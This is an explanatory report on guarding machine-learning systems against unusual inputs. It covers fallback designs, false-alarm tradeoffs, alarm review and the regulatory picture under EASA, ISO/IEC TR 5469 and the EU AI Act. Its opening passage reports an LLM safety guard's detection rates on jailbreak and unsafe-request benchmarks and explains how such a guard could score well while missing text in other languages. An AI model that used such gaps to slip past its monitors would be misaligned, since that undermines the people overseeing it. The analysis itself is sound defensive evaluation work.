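| Jailbreaks (JailbreakBench) | 45% | 67% | 72% |
| Unsafe requests that resemble safe ones (XSTest) | 88% | 91% | 87% |

The 2% is remarkable, but the safe texts were instructions to an assistant, so a guard that only distinguished instructions from social-media posts would also have done well. The guard's steady results on harmful text in over a dozen languages have a similar weakness. The researchers fitted it to English text and took the safe test requests from the same collection, so a guard could have scored well by flagging all text in other languages. The Swahili experiment shows that this can happen.

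The method would also need changes to check requests one at a time, because two of its four measurements compare each text with others in the same test batch. And it depends on a clean reference set. When the researchers used a collection whose "safe" replies contained a lot of profanity, neither their guard nor the classifiers did significantly better than guessing.

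## What should happen after an alarm, and what do regulators and standards ask for?

Engineers have to plan a fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm instead of using the model's output. The choice of fallback depends mainly on how soon the system must act and whether anything else can do the model's job. A bank's assistant can answer an off-topic request with a short refusal, and the customer loses a few seconds, but an air taxi that is about to land still needs information about its landing pad.

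### Leaving out the answer or replacing a value

The simplest fallback is to reject the input and give no answer. This works when someone can wait or find the answer another way. A chemist whose compound lies outside a model's applicability domain, for example, can test it in a laboratory.

Rejection can fail if later software treats a missing answer as a real one. Suppose an aircraft uses a person detector to check that its landing pad is clear, and the detector's guard returns an empty list of people whenever it rejects an image. An empty list normally means that the pad is clear, so the aircraft would land. The guard therefore needs to signal a rejection with something different from every normal output.

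People may also depend on a function that stops after an alarm. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers voice interfaces that can no longer understand a pilot in a noisy cockpit. According to EASA, muting the interface is not enough, and the system should offer another way to communicate, such as a screen.

Another fallback is to replace the suspect value with the last good reading or an estimate from other sensors. This requires knowing which value is wrong, and it is safe only while the substitute stays accurate. Suppose a drone descending at 1 metre per second loses its altitude signal at 25 metres and keeps using that reading. After five seconds it is at 20 metres, the lowest altitude in the ODD of DLR's person detector. If it descends further, the stored altitude will still be within the limits. The software should therefore mark substituted values and stop using them after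 a set time.

A substitute value can also hide a real fault. If software replaces the low flow reading from the pump's blocked pipe with the flow expected at that pump speed, the model receives a normal input while the pipe stays blocked.

### Switching to a backup or stopping

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts, without changes, ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. In one design the report describes, a monitor switches from the model to a backup built without AI, such as a conventional controller, when it detects a possible failure. The backup may perform worse than the model in ordinary conditions, as long as it is safe.

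A backup helps little if it has the same fault as the model. A conventional controller that uses the same dirty camera may also fail, and a second learned model may have the same gap in its training data. For systems that combine several models, TR 5469 suggests using different training data, sensors and development teams. EASA's concept paper mentions possible requirements that the safeguard be independent of the AI component.

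The backup also has to take over in time. Suppose a car travels at 95 km/h, or 26.4 metres per second, and its emergency brake slows it by 6 metres per second every second. The car needs 58 metres to stop. The fastest of the rain detectors tested by Cai and Koutsoukos took 0.66 seconds on average, which adds 17 metres, so the car needs about 75 metres. If the obstacle is 70 metres away when the rain becomes too heavy, the car will hit it at about 29 km/h, even though both the guard and the brake worked.

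Engineers can write this as a condition on the distance *d* to the obstacle:

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. A supervisor can apply the emergency brake when the condition is about to fail, even if the camera image looks ordinary. But it needs a distance measurement that does not come from the neural network it is supervising, for example from radar.

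TR 5469 describes more general methods of this kind, called barrier functions. They define a region that the system will not leave as long as its control inputs stay within a known worst case. The regions are typically conservative, so the backup may take over earlier than necessary.

A supervisor can also limit the model's output instead of switching it off, but simple limits can make the model pointless. If a learned speed controller usually chooses 50 km/h and a limiter caps it at 20 km/h, the car will nearly always drive at 20 km/h, which it could do without the model.

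If an anomaly score hovers around its threshold, control may pass back and forth between the model and the backup several times a second, which can itself cause problems. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds. For instance, the system might switch to the backup when the score exceeds 10 and return to the model only after the score has stayed below 7 for five seconds.

Moving to a safe state means ending the activity. Turning off the power is often enough for a factory machine, but it would make a drone fall. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. Freezing the simulated robot arm would often have let the moving box fall. The system therefore needs a safe state that it can reach from its current position and speed, so the guard may have to raise its alarm earlier.

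### Asking a person

A person can judge situations that no designer foresaw, but needs time to do so. A radiologist can spend several minutes on an X-ray that a guard has rejected, but a car at 95 km/h travels 132 metres in the five seconds a driver may need to look up and take control.

The person also needs to know what has gone wrong. In its concept paper, EASA asks designers to make the system diagnose a failure, explain how it affects the results and propose a solution. Once the person agrees, the system should help carry it out. Colours or sounds should draw attention to the failure.

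People can be unprepared for alarms because they are rare. EASA warns that people will come to rely on increasingly reliable systems without fully understanding how those systems can fail. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person also needs training, clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system and recover.

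Frequent false alarms can create more work than reviewers can handle. If an input check raises 360 false alarms an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, one hour of operation creates three hours of review work.

### When alarms make a system less safe

Suppose an air taxi makes 1,000 landings, and without a guard two would be dangerous because the model fails to detect a person. A guard prevents one of the two, but it raises an alarm on 200 landings. After each alarm the aircraft diverts to another pad, which uses battery charge and takes it over unfamiliar ground. Suppose also that 1% of diversions lead to an equally dangerous event.

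| | Alarms | Dangerous landings | Dangerous diversions | Total dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guard with many alarms | 200 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Guard with few alarms | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The guard with many alarms works as designed and catches half of the model's dangerous errors, but it sends a fifth of passengers to the wrong place and increases the danger overall. It would reduce the danger only if fewer than 0.5% of diversions went badly, because only one in 200 of its alarms is real. When a bad diversion is as harmful as a dangerous model error, a guard makes a system safer only if the risk of the fallback is lower than the share of alarms that prevent harm.

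A pilot who sees 199 needless alarms for every real one may start to ignore them. If the pilot dismisses nine in ten alarms without being able to tell which are real, the guard prevents only 0.1 dangerous landings on average, and the remaining diversions cause 0.2 dangerous events. The total is then 2.1, still slightly worse than with no guard.

Engineers can build a better guard, but a safer fallback may be easier to achieve. If the aircraft could hover for ten seconds and take more pictures before diverting, many false alarms might end without a diversion.

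### Learning from alarms

Alarms are also useful for maintenance, because they show where the bounds, the reference set or the model may need to change. Reviewers need the original input, the score, the bound or threshold that it crossed, and what happened next. They can then choose a response:

| What the reviewers find | What engineers should do |
|---|---|
| A sensor or earlier software was faulty | Repair it and leave the guard alone |
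| The input was within the intended conditions, and the model handles such inputs well | Add examples to the reference set or widen a bound, then recalibrate |
| The input was within the intended conditions, but the model was wrong | Collect more data, retrain the model and refit the guard |
| The input was outside the intended conditions | Keep rejecting such inputs, or extend the design and test it again |

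The change in the second row is the riskiest, because it lets in inputs that the guard used to stop. A few correct answers are weak evidence for such a change. If the model is right on all 30 independent inputs tested from a new range, its error rate there could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

Small changes to a limit can also add up. Suppose engineers start with a speed limit of 10 metres per second and raise it by 5% each month because the latest false alarms were only just above it. After a year the limit is about 18 metres per second. To prevent this, they can compare each proposed limit with the original specification and test the model across the whole range that the change would add.

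Reviewing only the alarms biases reviewers towards wider bounds, because they see the guard's false alarms but never its misses. They should also check a random sample of accepted inputs, which must be large when errors are rare. If the model is wrong on one accepted input in 1,000, reviewers must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Before installing a new version of the guard, engineers can run it on stored inputs, including every fault that an earlier version caught. If a wider flow limit would now accept the readings from the blocked pipe, they can find out before the pump does any damage. But replaying stored inputs cannot show how the guard will handle faults that have never occurred.

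Retraining changes the network's activations, so engineers have to refit and recalibrate any guard that uses them. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Adding mostly common examples can also make the model worse in rare but real conditions. If the guard then accepts more inputs, it may pass unusual ones that the model now handles less well.

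EASA's concept paper treats widening a system's operating conditions as a change that needs new evidence. If a company wants to use an approved system at another airport, for example, it should examine how the limits of the operational design domain differ and collect data to cover the differences. Most of the objectives for training and verifying the model then apply again, as do the objectives for monitoring and recording, which apply to every kind of change EASA lists.

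### What is law and what is guidance

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The EASA, ISO/IEC and Fraunhofer documents on monitoring a model are proposals or guidance.

EASA is working on more formal rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA describes them as a response to the section of the AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

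The most detailed EASA guidance on input guards is in the concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but it may refer to the paper when it assesses a particular project. Developers therefore have a practical reason to follow it. The paper asks them to build systems that can:

- monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both "range and distribution"
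- monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits and level of confidence
- record the results of this monitoring, along with the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards

A box test alone would not meet the first objective, because it checks the range of each input but not the distribution, which can drift while every reading stays in range. The objective does not specify a score, a threshold or an acceptable false-alarm rate, so developers have to justify their own. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* reports that EASA also gives only limited guidance on an earlier step, turning assumptions about the whole system into an operational design domain for the model.

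The recordings should show the type, time and severity of each deviation, and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. EASA distinguishes three uses for these data. The organisation operating the system uses them to monitor the system's daily safety, the developer to look for problems such as drift, and investigators to examine accidents. Some recording duties are already binding, whether or not an aircraft uses AI. For instance, large aeroplanes must carry crash-protected flight recorders.

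The concept paper also suggests monitoring the model's output and switching to a traditional backup when necessary, or letting the user turn the AI function off. These measures can make up for gaps in explaining the model or in the evidence about its training, but not for a missing safety assessment. Even with a good fallback, EASA plans at first to accept only applications in which the AI component contains no items at the most critical assurance levels.

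EASA (2026) released a draft third issue in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A fallback that depends on a pilot in the cockpit would not work for such systems.

The original edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The report follows a general order for reducing risk, in which engineers first make the design itself safer, then add protective devices, and finally give information to users. For the air taxi, this would mean fencing the landing pad before relying on a guard to stop a landing when the person detector may be wrong.

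TR 5469 concludes that simple boundaries are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data, particularly when inputs have many dimensions. It suggests choosing an anomaly detector that suits the data and monitoring the model's output, which can reveal errors on familiar inputs. Designers of a monitor should consider which faults it can detect, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform and what the system can do after an alarm.

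A follow-up series, TS 22440, will go further. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. These functions would include many simple guards and backups. The British standards body, BSI, says the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

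*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a voluntary catalogue for developers and auditors from the Fraunhofer research organisation. Its chapter on reliability treats robustness, intercepting model errors and estimating uncertainty as separate risk areas. For each area, the catalogue covers the risks, the criteria for success and the measures taken. It groups the measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding system or its operation. Much of a fallback lies in the surrounding system, so an auditor could examine the fallback as well as the model.
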